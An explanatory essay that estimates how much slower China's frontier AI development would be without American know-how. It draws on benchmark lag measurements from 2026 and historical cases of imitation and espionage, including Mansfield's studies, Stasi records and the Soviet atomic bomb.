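# How much slower China's frontier AI development would be without American know-how

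## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built the most capable ones, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have followed some months behind. The Chinese companies have had less computing power, but they have been able to use much of what Americans worked out first. They read American papers, build on models that American companies let anyone download, and train their own models on the answers that American models give. They may also have gained know-how through job changes and theft. The question here is how much more slowly they would progress without all this, which is harder to determine than how far behind they are today because nobody can test it by experiment.

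Siméon Campos, founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, raised the question in a short post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. He asked how much slower China would go if it lost access to American secrets about language models and had to push the frontier itself instead of catching up. He guessed more than twice as slow, probably worse, and asked readers for their own guesses. He reasoned that a lab in front must choose among all the ideas that could work, while a lab catching up only has to guess which route the others took.

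The post seems to date from around mid-2024, since one reply links to a paper from June of that year. It drew few replies, and they differed. One commenter suggested that scale alone might be enough, without new research, but named two obstacles that have little to do with secrets. Labs would need to get enough hardware and learn to spread one training run over several data centres so that no single site needs an extreme amount of electricity. Another commenter thought that Chinese labs were already pushing the frontier, and cited *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine* (2024). That paper is awkward evidence, because its method runs on LLaMa-3 8B, a small model from the American company Meta. The commenter partly conceded this, saying it was hard to say where Chinese labs would be without Meta's Llama models, but that they would probably not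 be much further behind, since they already had GPT-4-class models and did not worry about copyright when training them.

Neither Campos nor the commenters offered a calculation. To get any further one has to know what the secrets are secrets of.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. A model is *open-weight* if its developer lets anyone download the weights. Training sets the weights. It requires *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test ideas.

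The first stage is pre-training. The developer gathers trillions of words of text and code and has the model predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more probable. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The resulting model has learned a lot but isn't yet much use, because it only continues whatever text it receives.

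Post-training turns the model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers people prefer. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a test. Training then strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This technique produced reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in 2024.

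Before training a model at full size, developers have to decide how to design the network, how much code and mathematics to put in the data, and which problems the model should practise on. They do this by training many smaller models and comparing them. Many ideas fail, some of them only once the model gets big. The compute used in these trials is called *experiment compute*. In its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, attributes most of AI labs' compute spending to experiments rather than final training runs.

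Know-how should save the most on experiments. A lab that learns which of fifty ideas worked can skip testing the other forty-nine. The unpublished part of that knowledge, covering how to design, train and run a model efficiently, is called *algorithmic secrets*. The saving has limits, though. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still spend much more on experiments than on their final runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could look up the results.

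Know-how also helps at the other stages. In pre-training, a better recipe reaches the same capability with less compute. In post-training, a stronger model's answers can replace examples that the lab would otherwise have to pay people to write. Reinforcement learning is harder to borrow because, as Epoch AI explains, drawing on the researcher Nathan Lambert, a model typically has to learn broad reasoning skills from its own trial and error. A follower therefore still needs its own practice problems and compute. Even a follower that knew everything on the day of a rival's release would have to carry out a training run, which Epoch AI assumes would take three months, while the leader moved on. A follower could skip every stage only by stealing the model's weights, and that would give it one model without teaching it how to build the next.

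Researchers measure progress in AI methods in two ways. *Catch-up algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a capability that already exists. For example, matching last year's best model might have taken 100 units of compute then and take 30 now. *Frontier algorithmic progress* is the gain in the best attainable capability that comes from better methods at a given amount of compute. A country that follows others can rely on catch-up progress, but it would need frontier progress if it had to lead. A good record of reducing the compute needed for known capabilities is only indirect evidence that it could make frontier progress.

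### How know-how travels

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is an economist's model of what would happen if the leading country paused its AI development. It splits a follower's progress into two parts. *Own research* is the progress a follower makes from its own ideas, experiments and compute. *Diffusion* is the progress it draws from the leader by any route, lawful or not.

Publication is the most open way to share know-how, because a paper describes a method that anyone can try. An open-weight model offers more than a description, because another lab can take it apart, measure it and train it further. Engineers can also use a closed product's behaviour and scraps of public information to guess how its makers built it. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The word once meant only training on the full set of probabilities that the stronger model assigns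 to each possible next word, which outsiders usually cannot see. A strong model can also help without supplying training text, by grading a weaker model's answers or doing some of the lab's programming. Researchers take what they know to new employers and pass it on in casual conversation. Someone can also steal files containing algorithmic secrets or model weights.

Rivals also benefit from simply knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which seemed out of reach until Roger Bannister beat it in 1954. Once one lab has shown that an approach works, its rivals know that pursuing it will be worthwhile, and they put much more effort into it. Several labs had their own reasoning models within months of o1's release. Rivals can learn this way without spies or published papers, and a company can't prevent it while it keeps selling the product.

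Know-how also flows from China to the United States. American labs read the academic literature and can study Chinese open-weight models like anyone else, so a real severing of ties would probably hurt them somewhat too. Campos's question is only about China's speed.

### Lag, catch-up time and slowdown

The *frontier* is the set of most capable models that exist at a given date, including those their makers haven't released. People usually describe China's position relative to it by the *lag*, the number of months since the leader was at the follower's present level. *Catch-up time* is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. The *slowdown factor*, which Campos asked for, is the follower's present speed of progress divided by the speed it would have without American know-how. A factor of two means that a year's progress at the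 present speed would take two years.

An example from Gan shows how far apart these can lie. His follower is six months behind. The leader halts, and the follower needs twelve months to draw level, twice the lag. The reason is that the follower has plenty left to copy at first and less and less as it gets closer, so that it covers the last stretch almost entirely by its own research. Now suppose that the follower could copy nothing from the start, and that its slowdown factor is five. The distance it covers in six months at its present speed would take it thirty. Six, twelve and thirty months all describe the same follower on the same day. (On Gan's simplest assumptions the first two numbers in fact imply something very close to the third.)

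China's lag alone doesn't show how much slower its development would be without American know-how. Suppose two developers both stay six months behind the leader. One does all its own research but started later, while the other copies everything the leader does half a year afterward. Their test scores would look identical, but if the leader vanished, the copier would stop advancing while the other continued as before.

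Catch-up time is also different from the "forward-looking gap" in the Substack essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), written after Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The essay puts the backward-looking gap, which is the lag, at roughly five months and the forward-looking gap at between eight and a half and eleven. The forward-looking gap runs from the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the date at which Chinese trend lines would reach that model's estimated score. Those trend lines reflect conditions in which American labs keep working and diffusion continues as usual, so the figure measures neither catch-up time, which assumes American labs have stopped, nor the slowdown factor, which assumes Chinese labs have lost access to American know-how.

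### Four meanings of "without American know-how"

How large the slowdown is depends on what exactly China loses. Campos's phrase, access to secrets, could cover at least four situations, each of which takes away more than the one before:

1. No leaks. Chinese labs get no stolen files, no confidential knowledge from the people they hire and no gossip. They keep American papers, open-weight models and the use of American chatbots.
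2. No leaks and no distillation. American companies manage to stop Chinese labs from training on their models' outputs.
3. No leaks, no distillation and no American publications, whether papers or open weights. Chinese labs can still see from outside what American models are able to do.
4. No American leader at all. There is nothing to copy, and nobody has shown what is possible.

In all four, Chinese labs have the same chips as before. American controls on chip exports are a separate matter, although they interact with the loss of know-how. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, points out that finding better algorithms takes compute, because a lab with more of it can run more experiments. Losing borrowed results would therefore slow a country more if it were short of chips.

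The answer also depends on when the loss begins. Campos asked what would happen if China *stopped* having access, while the commenter who wondered where Chinese labs would be without Llama was asking about a past in which they had never had it. These questions can have very different answers. If access ended tomorrow, Chinese engineers would keep everything they have already learned and the weights they have downloaded. The slowdown might be slight in the first months and grow as that knowledge and those weights went out of date.

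Compared against this list, the published figures answer different questions. Campos's wording could refer to either end of the list. "Secrets" suggests the loss of leaks alone, but his argument is about a lab that has to find the path for itself, and a lab that could still read American papers and train on Claude's answers would still be catching up. "More than twice as slow" is therefore most fairly read as describing a world with no American leader. The factor of about five that follows from Gan's model also describes that world, because it comes from removing diffusion altogether. Nobody has measured this factor, which rests on judgements about lag and catch-up time that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

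Anthropic comes closest to giving a figure for the effect of losing distillation. It holds that if the United States and its allies acted now, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with at least several months today. But those actions include closing the loopholes through which Chinese labs obtain American chips, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of the longer lead would come from each measure. The figure also describes the size of a lead, not the speed of development, and it comes from a company that competes with the Chinese labs and is arguing for these policies. Epoch AI considers distillation separately and offers a weak guess that it narrows a tenfold disadvantage in compute by "several times". Converting that estimate into months takes further assumptions.

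Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much the loss of leaks alone, or of American papers and open weights, would slow China's frontier AI development. The newsletter essay *America First* lists, among AI metrics that "it would be good to have", the proportion of any given release by a lab outside the United States that derives from the public capabilities of American models.

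## How far behind Chinese models are

By most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models perform about as well as the best American ones did four to eight months earlier. The estimates vary partly because the models and tests differ, and partly because testers measure scores and then have to convert them into time.

### From a score to a number of months

Testers start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs, scored as a percentage. Averaging these percentages doesn't work well, because a two-point difference on a very hard test may mean more than a ten-point difference on an easy one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model a capability level and each task a difficulty level, choosing the levels that best fit all the results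 at once. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two levels.

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was about eight months behind American models, because it performed like GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, scored 1260. Every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a given task by ten, so the 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about fourteen times V4 Pro's odds. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance.

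Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works in a similar way, combining dozens of benchmarks. The estimated lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, depends on how its score is converted into months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* computed a provisional index score of 155.5 for K3 from early results, some of them Moonshot's own. The nearest American models were GPT-5.3-Codex, just below that score, and GPT-5.4 Pro, just above it. OpenAI had released them 5.3 and 4.4 months before K3, respectively, so the lag lies between those figures. Drawing a straight line through the scores of successive American leaders and finding where it crossed 155.5 gives a lag of 6.1 months. A rougher estimate uses the gap in points. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, scored 160, 4.5 points above K3. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September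 2024, so that gap equals a little under four months of progress.

All three answers use the same score, which has a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. At 14 points a year, that range is nearly four months of progress, so a difference of a month between two estimates means little.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gave 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record. A gap that small can still amount to months. K3's 155.5 on Epoch's scale is only 2.8 percent below Fable 5's 160, which is the four-to-six-month gap described above. The percentage depends on where a scale's zero lies, and Epoch's is arbitrary because Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

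### The measurements

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between Chinese and American models. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last day when the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. When the data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

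This kind of count grows by one day every day until the next Chinese release. Most other estimates compare release dates, so they measure the gap when a Chinese model has just come out and the gap is smallest. They would come out lower than Epoch's average even if everyone agreed on the scores.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only the hacking skill of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers GLM-5.2 on a wider range of subjects.

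| Chinese model | Test | American model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, network attack | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
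| GLM-5.2 | AISI, network attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

The short tasks show smaller lags than the simulated network attack, which requires a model to carry out a plan over many steps. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, so Chinese models have since narrowed the gap in this field.

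Kimi K3 then seemed to close the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end web coding in a ranking based on human preferences. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that rates models, gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The essay that computed K3's Epoch score puts the lag on that index at only 1.2 to 1.6 months when K3 is compared with neighbouring models, or 2.9 months using a trend line. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported his view under a headline that put the gap at a couple of weeks.

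The Artificial Analysis figure is less suitable here than Epoch's. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the index, so it measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. K3's performance is also very uneven. The Decoder reports that it scored about 39 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, where some American models score close to 90. Moonshot AI concedes in its announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

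Chinese models were also behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 got to step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In an interview with Froman, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations took the joint test to mean a lag of about six months in hacking, and put China's overall lag at six to eight months. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind overall, with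 a median guess of six.

Later estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven. The most recent estimate, from late November 2026, is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which cites an Epoch comparison putting GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article also suggests the gap could widen to nine months, but that is a forecast about restrictions that had only just come in. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. K3 had scored 57 in July, but the lower score doesn't show that Moonshot's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime.

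A lag of six months in 2026 may also mean a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, have been on average four months and eight index points behind the best closed models. That is a rate of 24 points a year, well above the long-run rate of 14. A country can therefore reduce its lag in months without narrowing the gap in capability.

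### Which way the figures err

Developers choose which results to publish and can train with particular tests in mind, and both practices make the lag look shorter than it is. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on a set of tests that CAISI had committed to in advance, some of them unpublished. The contrast is clearest in programming. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public set of software bugs, V4 Pro solved 74 percent and Opus 4.6 solved 79 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. GLM-5.2 did similarly badly on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed it above Opus 4.7 for coding.

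This doesn't explain everything, however. K3 scored 1543 on a private Artificial Analysis test of office work, second only to Fable 5's 1574, and Moonshot could hardly have tuned its model to files it had never seen.

Testers can also get less out of a Chinese model than its developer would, which makes the lag look longer than it is. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to tune its setup for them. When CAISI left out the wording that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 percent. On the other hand, Zvi notes that Moonshot's benchmark results for K3 all come from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses far more text than Fable or Sol do in similar tests.

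Unreleased models matter more, because public measurements of the lag mostly leave them out. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Froman observed in the summer that the leading American companies were not releasing their most advanced models to the public. If these companies hold models back for longer than before, the measured lag shrinks even when Chinese developers are no closer to the American frontier.

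Release dates can misstate the lag even for released models. It would be better to compare when each side finished training, but outsiders rarely know those dates. If both sides wait equally long before release, the delays cancel out. American companies probably wait longer because they do more safety testing, so the true lag might be a month longer than release dates imply. Epoch's table includes a larger discrepancy for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released in April 2025. No Chinese model had passed o3 by December 2025, so China was then eight months behind by release date and twelve by announcement date, although the version OpenAI released may have been better than the one it announced.

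Uneven skills make a single figure for the gap less useful, though they don't push it in any fixed direction. No single lag describes a model that leads in web design but trails badly in mathematics. For this question, the skills that speed up AI research deserve extra weight. K3 is level with Fable 5 at writing fast, low-level code for AI chips, and such code saves compute when a lab tries out new designs.

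These errors make the lag look too short more often than too long. Six to seven months is a reasonable estimate for released models in the autumn of 2026, and the lag behind the best models inside American companies is probably at least a month longer.

### Why the lag does not reveal China's own speed

Suppose the American frontier rises by 14 index points a year, and the late starter and the copier from the last section both stay seven points, or six months, behind it. The late starter gains all 14 points a year through its own research, while the copier gains three that way and eleven from diffusion. Without American know-how, the late starter would still gain 14 points a year and the copier would gain only three, so their slowdown factors are 1 and 4.7. Both followers, and every mixture in between, fit the same scores, so neither better benchmarks nor ten more years of data would separate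 them.

The persistent lag is weak evidence that Chinese labs depend on American know-how. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Following in this way tends to keep a lag steady, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. An independent developer would stay a constant distance behind only if it happened to match the leader's speed, including whenever the leader sped up. Chinese labs stayed within reach when reasoning models arrived and American progress quickened, so something probably links progress in the two countries. That link need not be American know-how, since better chips and rising investment could have sped up both countries at once.

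The narrowing of the lag is just as hard to interpret. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who say this is not the only explanation, and it stresses efficiency. Gaining points is also easier from a lower starting score, and the comparison covers the two fastest Chinese labs, so selection may explain part of the faster improvement.

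A lab that learns from American models' answers, a practice called distillation, should be strong in skills where those answers are plentiful and weak where American companies restrict them. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on hacking. But by CAISI's measurements, GLM-5.2 was closer to the American level in hacking than overall, the opposite of what this theory predicts. K3 was also compared with newer American models than GLM-5.2 was, and these included a large jump in hacking ability, so K3's poor results there could have arisen without any copying.

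Timing offers a better test. Epoch assumes that the training run alone takes three months when a lab copies a released model. If Chinese models regularly matched new American ones within a few weeks, copying couldn't explain it, except perhaps in the last stages of post-training. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, so a lag of six weeks, as on the Artificial Analysis index, would be evidence of independent ability. A lag of five or six months leaves plenty of time to copy. A Chinese lab reaching an important capability first would be stronger evidence. K3's lead in web design shows that Moonshot can get ahead in at least one area, but that area is narrow, since it reflects people's taste in web pages.

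The most informative evidence would be whether Chinese progress slowed after American companies stopped releasing models or cut off Chinese access to them. It would slow only if China depended on following those models, though perhaps not at once. ChinaTalk has estimated that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely, instead of six to seven. That estimate requires a judgement about how much following helps, which can't be inferred from the current lag. It also doesn't show how much slower China's development would be, since seven extra months of lag could build up over 14 months at half speed or over 28 months at three-quarters speed.

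Something like this interruption began in the autumn of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and DeepSeek was reportedly having difficulties as a result. In the same period, the US government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. If the lag now grows, lost know-how and lost compute could both be causes, and we couldn't tell from the lag alone how much each contributed.

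## Why copying costs less than discovering

Test scores and release dates can't show how much a follower gains from the leader's work. Researchers have sometimes studied this directly in other industries, by asking companies what copying cost them or by reading the spy agency files of a country that no longer exists. The gains they found range from almost nothing to most of a country's technical progress. A hypothetical example helps explain why the results differ so much.

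### A search among ten methods

Suppose a lab wants to teach its model a new skill and has ten candidate methods. Only one works, and each takes a month to test. The lab has no reason to prefer any of them, so it tries them in random order and needs 5.5 months on average. A rival that knows which method works needs one month, because it still has to carry the method out. For this task, the rival's slowdown factor is 5.5.

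Partial information also helps. If the rival hears only that five of the ten methods don't work, its average falls to three months.

The example so far assumes the lab knows that one of its ten methods will work, but discoverers usually don't know that. Suppose half of the lab's goals can't be reached by any of the ten methods. The lab spends an average of 5.5 months on each goal it can reach and ten months on each goal it can't, so it needs 15.5 months per success. A rival that pursues only goals somebody else has already reached needs 5.5 months per success, even if it knows nothing about the method that worked. In this example, the four-minute-mile effect of knowing that a goal can be reached makes the rival almost three times as fast.

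The number of possible combinations grows quickly when choices depend on one another. If three choices have ten options each, and the right option for one works only when the other two are also right, the discoverer faces a thousand combinations. It can't test them all, so it has to judge which are worth trying, while the copier tests one. Campos described this situation.

In practice, the factor should be smaller than these numbers. Good researchers don't pick at random, and if they usually find the right method on the second try, the factor is only two. Compute can also partly replace knowledge, because a lab can run tests side by side. With enough compute to test all ten methods at once, the discoverer finishes in one month, as fast as the copier, but uses ten times as much compute.

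The factor of 5.5 overstates the real slowdown, mainly because searching is only part of the work. Suppose the discoverer needs 5.5 months to find a method and the copier needs one, and both then need five months to build the product. The discoverer takes 10.5 months in total and the copier six, so the factor falls to 1.75. With twenty months of building, it falls to about 1.2. An estimate of the real slowdown therefore depends on how much of the discoverer's time goes into searching and how much into work that a copier must repeat.

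### What imitation saved manufacturers

The economist Edwin Mansfield, working with Schwartz and Wagner, published the first measurements of this kind in 1981. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data from firms in the American Northeast on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what imitation would take. The researchers counted everything from applied research to prototypes, factory equipment and the start of marketing, and included only lawful copying.

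On average, imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. At that ratio, a copier that had to discover the product itself would take about 1.4 times as long. The ratio varied widely between products. For about half of them, imitation took between 40 and 100 percent as long as the original innovation, so discovering them would take 1 to 2.5 times as long as copying them. The rest fell outside that range, and some copies took longer than the original had.

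About one in seven products cost at least as much to copy as to develop. In many of these cases, the innovator's patents didn't disclose know-how it had gained through long experience with related products. Patents were a weak barrier. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and the firms' median estimate was that a patent had raised the cost of copying by 11 percent. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and quicker, because the innovator would have had to reveal information it was keeping secret.

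The figure of 1.4 equals the slowdown factor only if the copier and the innovator are equally able. Mansfield compared the copier with the innovator, whereas the slowdown factor compares the copier with itself, with and without the innovator's example. A less able firm might take as long to copy a product as the innovator took to invent it, but twice as long to invent it on its own. Mansfield's method would then give a factor of 1, when the true factor is 2.

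### East Germany's stolen technology

East Germany ran one of the largest known programmes of industrial espionage, and its records survived. The Stasi, the state security ministry, had informants at companies such as IBM, Siemens and Texas Instruments. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses those records to estimate how the stolen information affected total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

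The Stasi's database listed 189,725 items of scientific and technical information received between 1968 and 1989, each with keywords describing its content. The economists Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign items to 16 industries. They tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in an industry after the Stasi had received more information about it, allowing for the industry's own research. Because the Stasi might have aimed its spies at industries that were about to catch up anyway, they also did the analysis using only information from informants who had been in place from the start, and looked at what happened after informants suddenly stopped reporting.

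"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" concludes that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of intelligence. The gains were largest in industries that were already close to the West German level, probably because East German engineers there were better able to use what they received.

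In their online appendix, Glitz and Meyersson report productivity growth for each industry over three-year spans. The simple average for East Germany is 3.8 percent, or about 1.3 percent a year, which compounds to about 24 percent over the 17 years from 1972 to 1989. If productivity had ended 13.3 percent lower, it would have risen less than 8 percent, or about 0.4 percent a year. This gives a rough slowdown factor of about three.

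This calculation is fragile. It gives the small leather industry the same weight as machine building, and it divides by a growth rate close to zero, so a modest change in the estimate changes the factor a lot. A working version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* estimated that the productivity gap would have been 9.5 percent larger without espionage. With that figure, the factor is only 1.7.

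The result is more extreme for electronics, the industry the Stasi targeted most heavily. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2020), summarising another working version of the research, reports that espionage raised productivity there by 41 percent. The appendix to the published paper shows that East German electronics grew by only about 30 percent over the whole period. These figures imply that productivity would have fallen without espionage, so a slowdown factor cannot be meaningfully calculated. The figures may not be exactly comparable because they come from different versions of the research, but East German electronics clearly depended on stolen technology for most or all of its progress.

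Even so, East Germany didn't catch up. Productivity in West German electronics grew by about 8 percent every three years, compared with less than 5 percent in the East. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the espionage a failure, arguing that secrecy clashed with the openness science needs and that spending on stealing technology left East Germany's own research short of money. Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage crowded out ordinary research. A country that loses access to stolen information can therefore make up some of the loss by moving people and money back into its own laboratories, though this takes time.

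East Germany is also an imperfect guide to China because Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to it, so it often had to steal technology instead of buying it. Chinese AI labs can read American papers and download American models, so losing stolen secrets alone would remove a smaller part of what they receive from abroad than it would have for East Germany.

More recent evidence on espionage that benefits China mostly concerns the victims. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms, 80 percent of them for China's benefit. Revenue and research spending at the targeted firms fell by about 40 percent within five years. Firms that spies targeted unsuccessfully had no such decline, which suggests that the thefts caused the losses.

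American exports in the affected industries also fell by 40 percent over a decade, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China's share of world exports in those industries grew as a result. They call the trade results less certain, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where spying had failed. Exports are also a poor measure of what a thief has learned, since a company may use stolen technology only at home, and some of the cases involved prices and market plans instead of technology. The study provides no way to calculate how much slower Chinese companies would have progressed without spying, but it shows that a victim's loss doesn't measure the thief's gain.

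### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists on the American project, had passed it secrets, including the design of the implosion device. The historian David Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviet project months or even years (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wrote that espionage had allowed his team "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Those phases are like the failed tests that a copier skips in the ten-method example.

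MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* gives a more definite figure of one to two years, which it credits to unnamed historians. MiGFlug is a commercial aviation site, so the figure deserves caution, but it is consistent with Holloway's view. The Soviet crash programme began in August 1945 and took four years. If it would otherwise have taken five or six years, the slowdown factor is between 1.25 and 1.5. Counting from 1943, when Kurchatov started work with a small team, lowers the factor to about 1.15 to 1.3.

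Contemporary forecasts of the Soviet bomb are an unreliable measure of how much time the stolen secrets saved, because they also depended on how capable the forecasters thought the Soviets were. Shortly before the Soviet test, MiGFlug notes, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a bomb, almost four years too late. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, gave three different ranges within three months of 1945 and settled on ten years in September. The New York Review of Books recalls that many people in the West regarded the Soviet Union as technologically backward. The gap between the forecasts and the actual date might suggest a much larger saving, but it also includes the forecasters' misjudgement of Soviet science. Forecasts of Chinese AI progress could be wrong for the same reason.

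The saving was modest partly because, even with a design, the Soviet Union had to obtain uranium and build a reactor itself, just as the copier in the example still had to spend five months building. It had also learned the most valuable fact without spies, since after Hiroshima everyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible. The factor of 1.25 to 1.5 therefore covers only the loss of stolen secrets, not the loss of knowing that a bomb would work.

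### Why stolen designs may not be enough

The political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. They were responding to the idea that a country starting late has an "advantage of backwardness" because it can use the leaders' research for free. Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but today China struggles to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard. In The Washington Post, the Gillis acknowledged evidence that China may have obtained sensitive American technology, but thought policymakers worried too much about it.

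Jet engines are hard to copy even with drawings. The Gillis point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Drawings may give the shape of every part, but the manufacturer still has to produce metals, coatings and software that work together almost perfectly. A country whose wider industry can't do this gains little from the drawings.

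Part of the problem is tacit knowledge, skill that people have acquired through practice but have not written down, and often could not. An experienced engineer may know from the sound of a machine that something is wrong, and a colleague learns to hear it by working alongside her. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks applies the point to drones and quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Tacit knowledge may explain why some of the products Mansfield studied were as expensive to copy as to develop.

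The Gillis' article drew several replies, including *Correspondence* by Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) in the same journal. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), Robert Farley accepted the argument for very advanced weapons that draw on many branches of industry, but noted that much of the military technology that spreads between countries, such as cruise missiles, is considerably easier to master. On his view, whether copying is worthwhile depends on the technology, so a finding about stealth fighters can't be assumed to hold for other technologies.

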